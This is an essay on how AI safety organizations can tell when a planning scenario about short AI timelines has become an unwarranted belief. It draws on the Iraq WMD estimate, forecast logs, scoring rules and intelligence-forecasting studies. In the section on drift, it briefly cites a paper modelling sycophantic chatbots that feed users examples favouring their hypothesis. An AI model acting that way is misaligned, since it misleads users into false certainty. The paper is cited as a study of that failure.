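# How AI safety organizations can notice when a planning scenario has become a belief

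## How a planning assumption can turn into a belief

AI safety organizations are the research groups, charities, funders and policy institutes that try to reduce the risk of serious harm from advanced AI. Much of their work depends on a guess about timelines, meaning how long it will be before AI changes the world drastically. Nobody can make that guess precisely. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives 2038 as his median, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. No organization can plan in detail for that whole range, so leaders pick one or two scenarios to prepare for. People who spend years preparing for one scenario may come to think it more likely than their evidence supports.

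### The terms

A *planning assumption* is a statement that an organization acts on as if it were true, however likely it thinks the statement is. Military planners have used the idea for decades, and Dewar (1993), in *Assumption-based planning*, offered the US Army a method for handling such statements. According to the management-training site Mind Tools, Dewar defines an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies current plans, and considers it important if its negation would change the plan significantly. An organization can plan around an assertion without believing it, as a firm does when it runs fire drills without expecting a fire. Problems start when people lose track of which of their statements are assumptions. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a later book on the same method, attributes many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders had "forgotten"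 they were making.

A *credence* is the probability a person gives to a statement. A *decision weight* is how much a scenario counts in choosing what to do, and it can reasonably exceed the credence when action matters more in that scenario. Ord thinks a good deal of the quarrel over timelines comes from mixing these up. People who worry about existential risk talk about the next few years because the stakes there are high and the chance is decent, while more conservative voices point to later dates because those are likelier. Both can be right. He recommends that governments and academics do more to hedge, which means giving short timelines somewhat more attention than their raw probability warrants. About the people already working on AI risk he has the opposite concern: they may have gone past hedging and be betting on short timelines. (He says he isn't sure, because it is hard to see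 the full portfolio of work.)

*Scenario capture* is a working label for a rise in credence in a scenario that is caused by planning around it rather than by evidence. Ord is concerned with where people put their effort, and he offers no evidence that their credences have shifted to match.

### From 20% to 60%

Imagine an organization of ten people who all think there is a 20% chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years. This is a realistic figure, since Ord's own is about 1 in 5. They also judge that their work would do six times as much good if AI came that soon, because the world would be least prepared then. Multiplying probability by stakes gives 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 for the short scenario and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for everything else, so the short scenario gets 60% of the decision weight, and they put 60% of their effort there. This split is exactly right if the returns to effort in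 each scenario are logarithmic, though other assumptions about returns would give other splits. They have made no mistake so far, since there is a serious case for concentrating on one scenario.

Two years later, the staff talk as if short timelines were 60% likely. Casual talk is poor evidence of what people believe, so suppose they would also write down 60% if asked. What led them to that estimate?

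The staff may have seen real evidence, but it would have to be strong. Going from 20% to 60% means going from odds of 1:4 to odds of 3:2, so everything they observed must, taken together, have been six times as probable if AI was coming within the five years as if it wasn't. That includes two years in which AI did not arrive. If the original 20% was spread evenly over the five years, those two years alone should have lowered the credence in the same deadline to about 13%. The rest of the evidence would then have to multiply the odds by ten.

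Shifts on that scale do happen. Ord reproduces a graph from the careers charity 80,000 Hours in which the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years until artificial general intelligence to about 5 within five years. Metaculus forecasters do not work from one organization's strategy document, so an organization whose credences moved along with theirs may have been responding to evidence rather than to its own plan. But outside opinion moves in both directions. Since 2023 Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading figure among those who expect AI soon, has moved his forecast later, and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI and a well-known proponent of long timelines, has moved his earlier. AI has advanced a long way since the organization wrote its plan, but that does not by itself justify tripling a credence.

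The average could instead rise because the staff changed. Suppose five of the original ten remain, all still at 20%, and the organization has hired twenty people whose credences average 70%. The average across the twenty-five is now 60%, although no individual has changed their mind. This is plausible because a plan for short timelines will appeal most to applicants who already expect them, and colleagues who don't may leave for places with plans for longer timelines. The newcomers could have excellent reasons for their 70%, but the organization still can't treat the rise in its average as a discovery about AI, since its hiring produced the rise.

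The remaining possibility is drift, in which the same people, with much the same evidence, give a higher number because they have been planning around the scenario. "Scenario capture" refers to this drift. A biased sample can be enough to cause it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models this problem formally for chatbots that agree with their users. The user favours a hypothesis h\*. An honest chatbot would draw examples from the process that generates the data, p(d | true process), but a sycophantic one draws them from p(d | h\*), as if the user were right. A user who treats these examples as ordinary observations and updates by Bayes' rule will approach certainty in h\*, although the examples contain no new information about the world. An organization that only commissions research on questions that arise under short timelines differs in that its findings are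 real, but it also risks treating a sample selected by its own plan as representative of the world.

The staff now believe the scenario is 60% likely, which is the same figure as the decision weight they started with. The planners reached that weight by multiplying the scenario's odds by six to account for the stakes. Evidence of the right strength would also multiply the odds by six, but only evidence bears on whether the scenario is true. Someone who remembers the 60% from the plan but forgets how the planners got it will come to believe the scenario is 60% likely without any further reasoning.

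A safeguard has to distinguish between evidence, turnover and drift as causes of a rise in the average estimate, because each calls for a different response. An alarm that sounds whenever the average passes 40% can't do this, since any of the three could set it off. If real evidence caused the rise, staff who talked themselves back down to 20% would be making an error as large as the one they feared. More than one cause can be present at once, which makes them harder to separate.

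### The 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons

The best-documented case of an organization dropping the uncertainty from its judgments comes from American intelligence. In October 2002 the US agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint statement of their views, on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Most of them judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. They also judged that it had biological weapons and up to 500 metric tons of chemical agent. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. The WMD Commission (2005), the presidential commission that investigated the failure, said the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgments.

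The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq accepts that analysts had reason to suspect hidden weapons, since Iraq had used chemical weapons and had concealed a large nuclear programme before 1991. It criticises them because this hypothesis "hardened into a presumption". Successive nuclear assessments show roughly how quickly that happened. In October 1997 the agencies had no firm evidence that Iraq had begun to rebuild its nuclear programme. In 1999, after UN inspectors had left, they still had no specific evidence but noted that Iraq now had more opportunity. In December 2000 Iraq did not appear to them to have taken major steps. In October 2002 most agencies held, with "moderate confidence", that Iraq had rebuilt the programme.

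The change was partly a response to new evidence that emerged in between. In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA took to be parts for uranium centrifuges. But the tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, and the Department of Energy's experts thought rockets were the more likely use. CIA analysts treated the rocket explanation as a probable cover story. The commissioners remarked that almost nothing could disprove this theory. A review that the CIA itself published found that the analysis of Iraq's weapons had relied heavily on information from before late 1998 and on "untested, long-held assumptions", which makes it hard to attribute the growing confidence to better knowledge.

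The commissioners' name for one of the faults was *layering*: analysts built a judgment on an earlier judgment and did not carry the earlier one's uncertainty forward. (The Senate Intelligence Committee had used the word the year before, as the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned* reported.) The claim that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons is the clearest example. Satellite photographs showed tanker trucks of a distinctive type at suspect sites. From there analysts reasoned as follows:

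1. Trucks of this type mean chemical weapons activity.
2. There are so many of them that Iraq must already have deployed chemical weapons with its forces.
3. For that, Iraq must have restarted production within the past year.

The commissioners put no probabilities on these steps, but suppose an analyst thought each of the three was 80% likely if the earlier ones were true. The analyst should then have thought the whole chain about 51% likely (0.8³). Anyone who treats each likely step as true before moving to the next will end up feeling certain of the conclusion. In this case the first step was false. After the war, imagery analysts re-examined one of the sites with the strongest indications and concluded that they had been looking at conventional maintenance and logistics.

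The estimate of the stockpile's size changed in the same way. Earlier in 2002 the agencies put it at 10 to 100 tons. In the October estimate they raised it to at least 100 and possibly 500, although they admitted in the same document that they had "little specific information" on the stockpile. They based these numbers largely on gaps in Iraq's accounting and on what Iraq could have produced. Layering also happened across subjects. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been coming to think that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Then an informant code-named Curveball made up a story about mobile biological weapons plants, and the chemical analysts reasoned that a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other.

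There was also a sampling problem like the one in the chatbot case. Analysts believed that truck traffic had increased from March 2002, the month in which the United States expanded its satellite coverage of suspect sites. The expansion was part of an effort that more than doubled imagery collection on Iraqi weapons over 2001 and 2002. Some of the places in the new pictures had no earlier baseline. The commissioners concluded that the apparent increase in traffic may have been at least partly due to the added coverage. Suspicion of Iraq had led to more pictures, and analysts who did not know about the change in coverage read the extra pictures as more Iraqi activity.

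Most of this case involves a belief that grew stronger, not a scenario adopted for its stakes, but one part comes closer to scenario capture. Analysts told the commission that they leaned towards worst-case analysis because American troops were about to face whatever Iraq had. That is a sensible way to decide on precautions, since soldiers should carry gas masks even when a threat is merely possible. But the agencies did not tell readers of the estimate that they had done this, and readers took the result for what the agencies believed. An Energy Department analyst recalled that the department, which doubted the evidence about the tubes, had not wanted to say just before a war that Iraq wasn't rebuilding its nuclear program. Lord Butler's 2004 inquiry into British intelligence described a similar risk. The Irish Times' *Blair unscathed despite 'flawed' intelligence* quoted its warning that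 worst-case estimates, "shorn of their caveats", could become the "prevailing wisdom".

The American estimate did contain caveats, but not every reader had read far enough to see them. John McLaughlin, a senior CIA official, conceded in remarks broadcast by PBS that the summary at the front lacked them, while the full text explained the doubts and dissents at greater length.

The Iraq case is an imperfect guide for an AI safety organization. The agencies gave no percentages, so nobody can say how much their confidence rose or how much of the rise came from the tubes. The commissioners also knew the answer when they wrote their report. And Iraq was in fact hiding things, which gave analysts a ready excuse for finding nothing, whereas an AI safety organization works mostly from public evidence. But layering requires neither secrecy nor an adversary. A strategy memo might give short timelines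 a 20% probability, the next year's plan might cite the memo as the reason to prepare for them, and a job advertisement based on the plan might simply say that timelines are short. Something like this has already happened to a published scenario. When Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027*, the year in the title was an early, illustrative date and no longer his median estimate. Ord notes that many news outlets reported it as a sharp prediction. Those outlets were outsiders, though, and had less reason to remember the caveat than the people who wrote it.

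### Four ways of checking

Organizations have four main practices for catching this kind of error, and each of them observes something different.

- A *forecast log* is a dated record of probabilities for events that somebody later checks and scores, so it observes outcomes.
- *Re-elicitation*, asking the same people the same probability question again at set intervals, observes stated credences.
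- Assigning people to argue for a neglected scenario observes arguments, and in particular whether the organization can still answer a good case against its plan (Israeli military intelligence had a unit for this, and was surprised on 7 October 2023 all the same).
- Changing the scenario used for planning observes the plans themselves, since it forces people to find out which of their projects make sense only if the usual assumption is true.

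## How a forecast log works and what it can detect

A forecast log is usually a table. Each row has a question about a future event, a deadline, a probability and a space for the outcome. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, filled in such tables when they wrote up their grants. In *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, Prieto (2022) showed the format to a workshop on forecasting existential risks. One of his sample rows gave a 40% chance that the workshop's hosts would run an event on that subject by 1 July 2022, and he had scored it "True".

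An organization can use a forecast log to check its forecasters, by comparing their probabilities with how often the events happened. It can also use the log to check its planning scenario, by comparing events with what the scenario led people to expect. The second use matters more for detecting scenario capture, and it requires staff to record some numbers that an ordinary log leaves out.

### Finding the assumptions

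Staff have to find their assumptions before they can test them, and nobody may have written down the ones that matter. US intelligence analysts use the *key assumptions check* for this, a structured analytic technique described in the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*. The analysts write down their current view, then list every premise it depends on, including the unstated ones. For each premise, they ask why it must be true and whether it would still hold in other conditions. They keep only the premises that the view can't do without, and note what information would undermine them.

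The imaginary ten-person organization from the previous section puts 60% of its effort into preparing for transformative AI within five years. Its plan probably rests on assumptions like those described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026). According to the report, people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the early 2030s tend to assume that current AI architectures need only incremental improvement, that AI will spread through the economy quickly, and that AI systems will speed up AI research. If the organization works on dangerous systems inside AI companies, it might find that its plan doesn't depend on AI spreading quickly, since slow adoption elsewhere would change little. The plan would still depend on current architectures needing only incremental improvement.

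American analysts also have rules for handling assumptions, set out in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive better known as ICD 203 and issued by ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. It requires analysts to distinguish the information they have collected from their own assumptions and judgments. It defines an assumption as a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a judgment as a conclusion drawn from information, analysis and assumptions. When an argument depends on an assumption, or an assumption fills an important gap in the information, analysts should state it, explain what would follow if it were wrong and, where appropriate, name indicators that would change the judgment. They should also explain how a major judgment differs from the one they previously published. Under these rules, the analysts who wrote about Iraq's tanker trucks would have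 had to state as an assumption that trucks of that type meant chemical weapons activity.

All of this applies to an AI safety organization with little change, but the organization needs to repeat the exercise. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), a companion to the CIA's, recommends periodic reviews of the quality of information to keep assumptions and weak judgments from "becoming fact over time". The Marine Corps University's *3-21 Assumptions*, a lesson for military planners, advises them to record assumptions and track which ones events confirm. It adds that assumptions belong in a plan but not in the order to carry it out, because by then they have become risks. An AI safety organization plans and acts at the same time, so it never reaches a point where someone must look at the list again, and it has to schedule the reviews.

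### From an assumption to a question

Staff can't check in a few months whether transformative AI will arrive within five years, so they need indicators, which are observable events that are more likely under one scenario than under its rivals. Sarma and colleagues suggest two: AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either should make planners who expect long timelines less confident. An organization that already plans for short timelines also needs events that its scenario predicts for the near future and a rival scenario does not. If those events don't happen, that is evidence against its scenario.

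*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to find such events, developed at the Forecasting Research Institute. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three *superforecasters* (generalists with excellent track records) for about an hour each. They first asked each person for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then for earlier events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would shift that probability a lot. A team of writers turned the answers into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how much they would change their minds about the extinction risk if it did or didn't happen.

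The researchers ranked the questions by *value of information*, which is how far each possible answer would move a person's belief, weighted by how likely that answer is. Suppose the organization's planning scenario makes an indicator 70% likely and the rival scenario makes it 40% likely. Someone with a 20% credence in the planning scenario should expect the event with probability 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 46%. If it happens, Bayes' rule raises their credence to 30%, and if it doesn't, their credence falls to 11%. The average of the two, weighted by 46% and 54%, is 20%. This average always equals the starting credence, because someone who expected their credence to rise or fall on average should have changed it already. Staff who find that every possible outcome would strengthen their belief in the planning scenario have therefore made a mistake, which they can discover while filling in the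 log, before any question resolves.

Popular questions are often poor indicators. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most users on two forecasting platforms, and nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. The best platform question would resolve about 0.3% of the forecasters' uncertainty about extinction, while the best question from the interviews would resolve about 6%. These figures rest on eight people's predictions of their own reactions, which may be wrong. The procedure also took a lot of work, and the researchers suggest holding shorter interviews and taking one or two questions from each.

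An indicator becomes a forecasting question when two people who disagree about AI would still agree on whether it had happened. One concern raised in the interviews was that AI systems might take over administrative decisions and use them against people. The finished question covers cases such as AI systems freezing assets, affecting at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) includes old forecasts that differ in how easily they can be scored. Anyone can check the 1972 forecast that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Scoring a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 requires deciding what "reliable" meant.

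A usable question about short AI timelines might rely on the evaluation group METR, which estimates how long a task AI agents can complete on their own. Sarma and colleagues cite a finding that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate it grows 3.3-fold in a year. To check whether progress has sped up, a forecaster could therefore ask, "Will METR publish an estimate in 2027 at least four times as long as its longest before 2027?" The question still needs a rule for what happens if METR changes its tests or stops publishing. AI benchmarks often become too easy within two years, and Muehlhauser found that the statistics needed to check even plain population forecasts could be missing or contradictory.

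### Recording and resolving

Each person should write down a dated probability before hearing anyone else's. Words are too vague to score. On ODNI's standard scale, "likely" covers 55% to 80%, so an analyst who uses it would be right whether such events happen 60% or 75% of the time. To test a scenario, staff also need to estimate how probable each event is if the planning scenario is true, and how probable it is if the rival scenario is true.

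Someone other than the forecaster should then decide whether each prediction came true. At Open Philanthropy, the person who wrote a prediction usually scored it too. Prieto saw no easy way around this, because some predictions were so specific that only the grantee knew the answer, and the forecaster was the grantee's contact. He worried that forecasters might game the scoring, "even if subconsciously". Some predictions were never scored because finding the answer would have taken too much work. Self-scoring is a particular problem for an organization worried about capture, because the people who believe in the scenario would be deciding whether its predictions came true. Questions about public events avoid most of this problem, because an outsider can resolve them without confidential information.

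Even outside judges may be unable to score a badly worded forecast clearly. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, had subject experts check a Canadian intelligence unit's forecasts, and about 20% of those with numeric probabilities were too ambiguous to judge clearly. The experts gave these a partial score or marked them unknown. This is better than silently dropping them, because readers can see how much the result depends on them.

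### Scoring

Suppose the organization has ten resolved forecasts. Staff gave five events a 90% chance, and four of those happened. They gave the other five a 30% chance, and one happened.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Total squared error | Total logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 0.85 | 2.72 |
| 30% | 5 | 1 | 0.85 | 2.63 |
| All | 10 | 5 | 1.70 | 5.35 |

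The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. The scores for the ten forecasts add up to 1.70, so the Brier score is 0.17. Forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

Mandel and Barnes use a standard formula that splits this number into its causes:

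Brier score = outcome variance − discrimination + calibration error

- *Outcome variance* is the share of events that happened times the share that didn't, here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It depends on the questions and not on the forecaster.
- *Discrimination* compares how often events happened in each group with how often they happened overall. Events in the 90% group happened 80% of the time and those in the 30% group 20% of the time, against 50% overall. Both gaps are 0.3, so the mean squared gap is 0.09. Higher is better.
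- *Calibration error* compares each stated probability with how often the events happened. The gaps are 0.9 − 0.8 and 0.3 − 0.2, so the mean squared gap is 0.01. Lower is better.

And 0.25 − 0.09 + 0.01 is 0.17, as before.

Scoring calibration and discrimination separately matters because good calibration alone is easy to fake. Muehlhauser (2016) points out in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* that if half of a set of statements are true, someone who answers 50% to all of them is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which ones are true. Prieto reported a calibration error of 0.004, lower than the Canadian analysts' 0.016, yet his overall score was worse, at 0.217 compared with their 0.074. Nearly all of the difference came from discrimination, but we can't determine from the logs how much of that was due to the analysts' skill and how much to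 easier questions.

Both the Brier score and the *logarithmic score* are *proper* scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Some plausible rules reward exaggeration instead. If the penalty were the distance between probability and outcome, someone who believed 60% would expect to lose 0.48 by reporting 60% and only 0.40 by reporting 100%. Under the Brier score, the same exaggeration raises the expected loss from 0.24 to 0.40.

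The logarithmic penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. It averages 0.54 for the ten forecasts, compared with 0.69 for always saying 50%. One advantage is that it penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily than the Brier penalty does. If an event doesn't happen, having given it 99% instead of 90% raises the Brier penalty from 0.81 to 0.98 but doubles the logarithmic penalty from 2.3 to 4.6. Having given it 100% makes the logarithmic penalty infinite, so an organization that uses this penalty should probably not let people enter 0% or 100%. Another advantage is that it leads directly to a test of the planning scenario.

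### Testing the planning scenario

An organization can treat each scenario as a forecaster. For example, it picks ten indicators and records that each has a 70% chance of occurring if the planning scenario is true and a 40% chance if its rival is. We assume for now that the indicators are independent within each scenario, so knowing one outcome would not help predict another. Two years later, five have occurred.

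Each event that occurred was 0.7/0.4 times as likely under the planning scenario, and each that failed to occur was 0.3/0.6 times as likely. Multiplying these gives the *likelihood ratio*:

(0.7/0.4)⁵ × (0.3/0.6)⁵ ≈ 0.51

The results were about half as probable under the planning scenario as under the rival (a ratio of 0.51). The logarithmic score gives the same answer, since the planning scenario's total penalty is 7.80 and the rival's is 7.14, and the difference of 0.67 is the negative logarithm of that ratio. Multiplying the starting odds of 1:4 by 0.51 gives 0.13, a credence of about 11% in the planning scenario. Five successes out of ten was closer to the four expected under the rival than to the seven expected under the planning scenario, though the staff may have felt it was a respectable showing for their scenario.

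| Indicators that occur | Likelihood ratio | Credence, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.15 | 4% |
| 5 | 0.51 | 11% |
| 6 | 1.8 | 31% |
| 7 | 6.3 | 61% |
| 8 | 22 | 85% |

Seven successes would justify roughly the rise from 20% to 60% that looked suspicious in the previous section. If only five occur and the staff still say 60%, they need other evidence that favours their scenario by nearly twelve to one. They may have it, since a log never contains everything people know, but they should be able to say what it is. If they can't, the log has detected a rise that the recorded evidence doesn't explain, although it can't show whether turnover or drift caused it.

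The result depends on the probabilities people assign at the start. If the planning scenario had made each indicator 60% likely instead of 70%, five successes out of ten would give a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and the credence would stay at 20%. Unless the number was written down beforehand, someone attached to the scenario can decide after five failures that it never implied 70%. Chance can also mislead, because seven or more of the ten indicators will occur about 5% of the time even if the rival scenario is true.

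An ordinary log, with one probability per question, would hardly reveal the problem. Staff who hold a 20% credence should enter 46% for each of these indicators, as worked out above, and staff who have drifted to 60% should enter 58%. If five of the ten occur, the first group gets a Brier score of 0.252 and the second gets 0.256, a difference nobody would spot even though the credence has tripled.

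### How many forecasts it takes

People usually want a forecast log so they can check for overconfidence, which is common. Muehlhauser reports that without training, statements people make with 90% confidence might be true only 70% of the time. He thinks a few hours of practice with feedback can fix much of this. But most of the practice uses trivia questions, and someone who becomes less overconfident about trivia may be just as overconfident as before about the scenario they work on all day.

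In a slightly milder case, an overconfident team's 90% claims are true 75% of the time. Out of 20 resolved claims, a calibrated team would average 18 true and the overconfident team 15. If the organization treats five or more failures as a warning, a calibrated team would trigger it by chance 4% of the time and the overconfident team 59% of the time. With a log of 20 forecasts, the organization would therefore miss this fairly large fault about two times in five. One time in eleven, the overconfident team would get 18 or more right and appear calibrated.

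With 40 forecasts and a warning triggered by eight failures, the chance of catching the fault rises to 82%, with the same 4% risk of a false alarm. All 40 must be claims made at about 90%, because a 60% forecast is weak evidence of how someone behaves when nearly certain. If staff resolve 30 questions a year and make a fifth of them at 90%, they will need almost seven years to collect 40. By then the five-year deadline in their planning scenario will have passed. Asking ten colleagues the same 20 questions does not produce 200 independent tests, because one surprise will make most of them wrong at once.

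### Weak questions

Correlation between indicators distorts the scenario test even more. Suppose ten indicators all measure how well AI writes software, and always rise or fall together. If all ten occur, someone who treats them as independent will multiply the odds by 1.75 ten times, a factor of 269, and go from 20% to over 98%. But they have seen only one event, which justifies 30%. Real indicators fall somewhere between independent and perfectly correlated, and it is hard to know where. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* acknowledges that the correlations between its indicators are unknown, so it can't determine how people would respond to combinations of them. A cautious organization can group indicators by what drives them and count each group roughly once.

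Some indicators are poor tests of a scenario because its rivals predict them too. For example, almost everyone expects AI companies to release better models next year. If an event is 95% likely under the planning scenario and 90% likely under a rival, its occurrence multiplies the odds of the planning scenario relative to the rival by only 1.06. People can still experience a run of such events as the scenario coming true, particularly if the scenario is a vivid, detailed story. A high share of correct predictions on a scorecard, such as the one Kokotajlo and his colleagues have made for *AI 2027*, is therefore evidence for the scenario only if its rivals would have got more of them wrong.

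Easy questions also make a forecaster look more skilled. Forecasting 95% on each of twenty events that everyone knows will happen produces a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0025. Scoring a simple rule on the same questions gives a fairer comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* did this for a large tournament on existential risks, and found that individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. An organization could add a column to its log for each rule's prediction.

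A plan can also influence which questions people put in the forecast log. The Defense Intelligence Agency warns against questions that contain an assumption, such as whether Taiwan's government will collapse when China launches rockets at it. "Which company will lead when AI takes over AI research in 2029?" has the same fault. It can't be scored if the takeover doesn't happen, and people have to imagine that it will in order to answer. Someone who doubts the scenario should write at least some of the questions.

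### Events too distant to score

The belief an organization most wants to check is usually about something years away. Muehlhauser looked for studies on the accuracy of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them. Many of the forecasts were vague, few came with probabilities, and as far as he could tell, nobody involved in the best-known exercises had ever checked how the forecasts turned out. Better-run forecasting tournaments mostly ask about the near future. Most questions in the Good Judgment Project, for example, had a horizon of one to six months.

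There is no record for AGI, because it has not happened. Sarma and colleagues warn that people who are well calibrated on short, precise questions may be badly calibrated on long, fuzzy ones. The little evidence that exists supports them. In the existential risk tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-run risks. The accurate forecasters did not cluster around any one view of the danger, so an organization's good scores on this year's questions are not a reason to trust its view of the next decade.

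Forecasts of rare events have the same problem over any time horizon. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) quotes Nassim Taleb and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who wrote in 2013 that nobody had worked out how to run a tournament that tests probabilities below 1%. Even if a forecaster correctly gave each of 100 independent events a 1% chance, there would be a 37% chance that none of them happened.

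Near-term indicators are the obvious substitute, but they may be weak for very distant outcomes. In the adversarial collaboration, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spend eight weeks looking for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds about an existential catastrophe by 2100. One of the best questions they found would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. A scenario with a deadline five years off should have better indicators, because more of what it predicts has to happen soon, but few are likely to be as informative as the 70% and 40% in the example.

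For questions that will not resolve in time, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends *reciprocal scoring*, in which forecasters earn points for predicting each other's judgments. This gives them a reason to think hard about a distant question now. But if a planning scenario has already become a belief inside an organization, the method would reward whoever best predicted that belief. It could help with this problem only if forecasters had to predict the judgments of people outside the organization.

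An organization can therefore have an excellent score and still hold a captured belief. Suppose it has resolved 50 short-range forecasts with an average Brier score of 0.10, and its staff also say there is a 60% chance of transformative AI by the deadline, when their evidence supports 20%. That forecast doesn't affect the average until the deadline. If the deadline passes without transformative AI, the forecast scores 0.36, whereas a forecast of 20% would have scored 0.04. This makes the average over 51 forecasts only 0.006 worse than it would have been with the 20% forecast. Prieto points out that an event's probability has nothing to do with its importance, and a plain average gives the organization's central belief the same weight as a forecast about a grantee's next hire.

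## What scored forecasts have shown in intelligence agencies

Few intelligence agencies have checked their forecasts against what happened, and the two largest studies of security professionals' judgments seem to contradict each other. In one, Canadian analysts were more accurate than they thought. In the other, most participating officials would have scored better by answering 50% to every question.

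### The Canadian log

The log that David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored began as Barnes's attempt at quality control when he ran the Middle East and Africa division of the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, the Canadian government's strategic analysis unit. Mandel wrote in Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, that Barnes had given his analysts a fixed set of phrases with numerical equivalents, such as 10% for "very unlikely" and 90% for "almost certain". The analysts included the numbers in internal versions of their reports and left them out of the finished ones. Barnes was already tracking how events turned out when he met Mandel, a behavioural scientist, who offered to do the statistics.

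Fifteen analysts made 3,881 judgments between March 2005 and December 2011, but Mandel and Barnes could score fewer than half of them. A quarter were explanations of past or current events, and another 15% were conditional, of the form "if X happens, Y is likely". That left 2,315 plain forecasts, of which 1,943 had numbers. Two outside experts could say clearly whether the event had happened in 1,562 cases, and a few smaller exclusions brought the total down to 1,514. (On 50 forecasts that both experts judged, they agreed 90% of the time.)

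These 1,514 forecasts were very good. Leaving aside a few that gave a 50% chance, 94% were on the right side of 50%. The Brier score was 0.074, and the forecasts explained 76% of the variance in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best political experts in an earlier study by Philip Tetlock. The exclusions don't seem to explain this accuracy. When Mandel and Barnes included the ambiguous cases with partial scores, the Brier score rose only to 0.090. Counting the forecasts without numbers as 50% gave 0.097.

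The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes found that replacing every 75% with 90% and every 90% with 100% cut the typical gap between stated and observed frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. Underconfidence was worse on questions that mattered more to policy makers and on harder questions, even though hard questions usually make people overconfident. Mandel and Barnes favour accountability as the explanation, because analysts have to defend each forecast to a manager and then to sceptical readers, and they know how much a mistake on an important question would hurt them.

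Two findings from a follow-up study count against the worry that the questions were easy. One of the published examples gives a 10% chance that either of two countries will decide to launch a war in the next six months, and forecasts like that usually turn out well. In the follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) examined 3,622 forecasts expressed in words, of which 1,609 were worded too imprecisely to convert into probabilities. Among the rest, the key judgments were as accurate as the others. Near-certain forecasts, which should be the easy ones, separated events from non-events less well than the less certain forecasts did. The analysts also easily beat several kinds of guesswork, but comparing them with a rival forecaster on the same questions would have been a harder test.

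*Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) looked back on roughly a decade of the Canadian research. It reported that forecasts were equally accurate and equally underconfident whether or not analysts had attached numbers to them. But forecasts expressed in words lost much of their accuracy if readers had to decide for themselves what the words meant. Mandel and Irwin urged agencies to use numbers and to track their accuracy, which most did not do. It is unclear whether the Canadian unit still does.

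### Officials answering a survey

For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials at four institutions that train senior security staff, and collected 63,130 judgments. Each person estimated the probability that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most statements were about present facts, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and some were forecasts.

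Statements that officials rated 90% likely were true about 57% of the time. When they answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. The officials had some knowledge, since the statements they rated more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. Friedman calculated that 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer.

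He also had a random subset of officials read a page before the survey explaining that earlier participants had been overconfident, with a graph of the results. They spent an average of two minutes on it and scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others. That is a real gain for so little reading, but even the trained group did worse than someone who always says 50%. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts.

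This training would do little about scenario capture, because it works by making people more cautious, which moves their answers towards 50%. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years and most of the staff have drifted to 60%. More caution might bring them down to 55%, but it might also move a colleague who had stayed at 20% up to 25%, further from the right answer.

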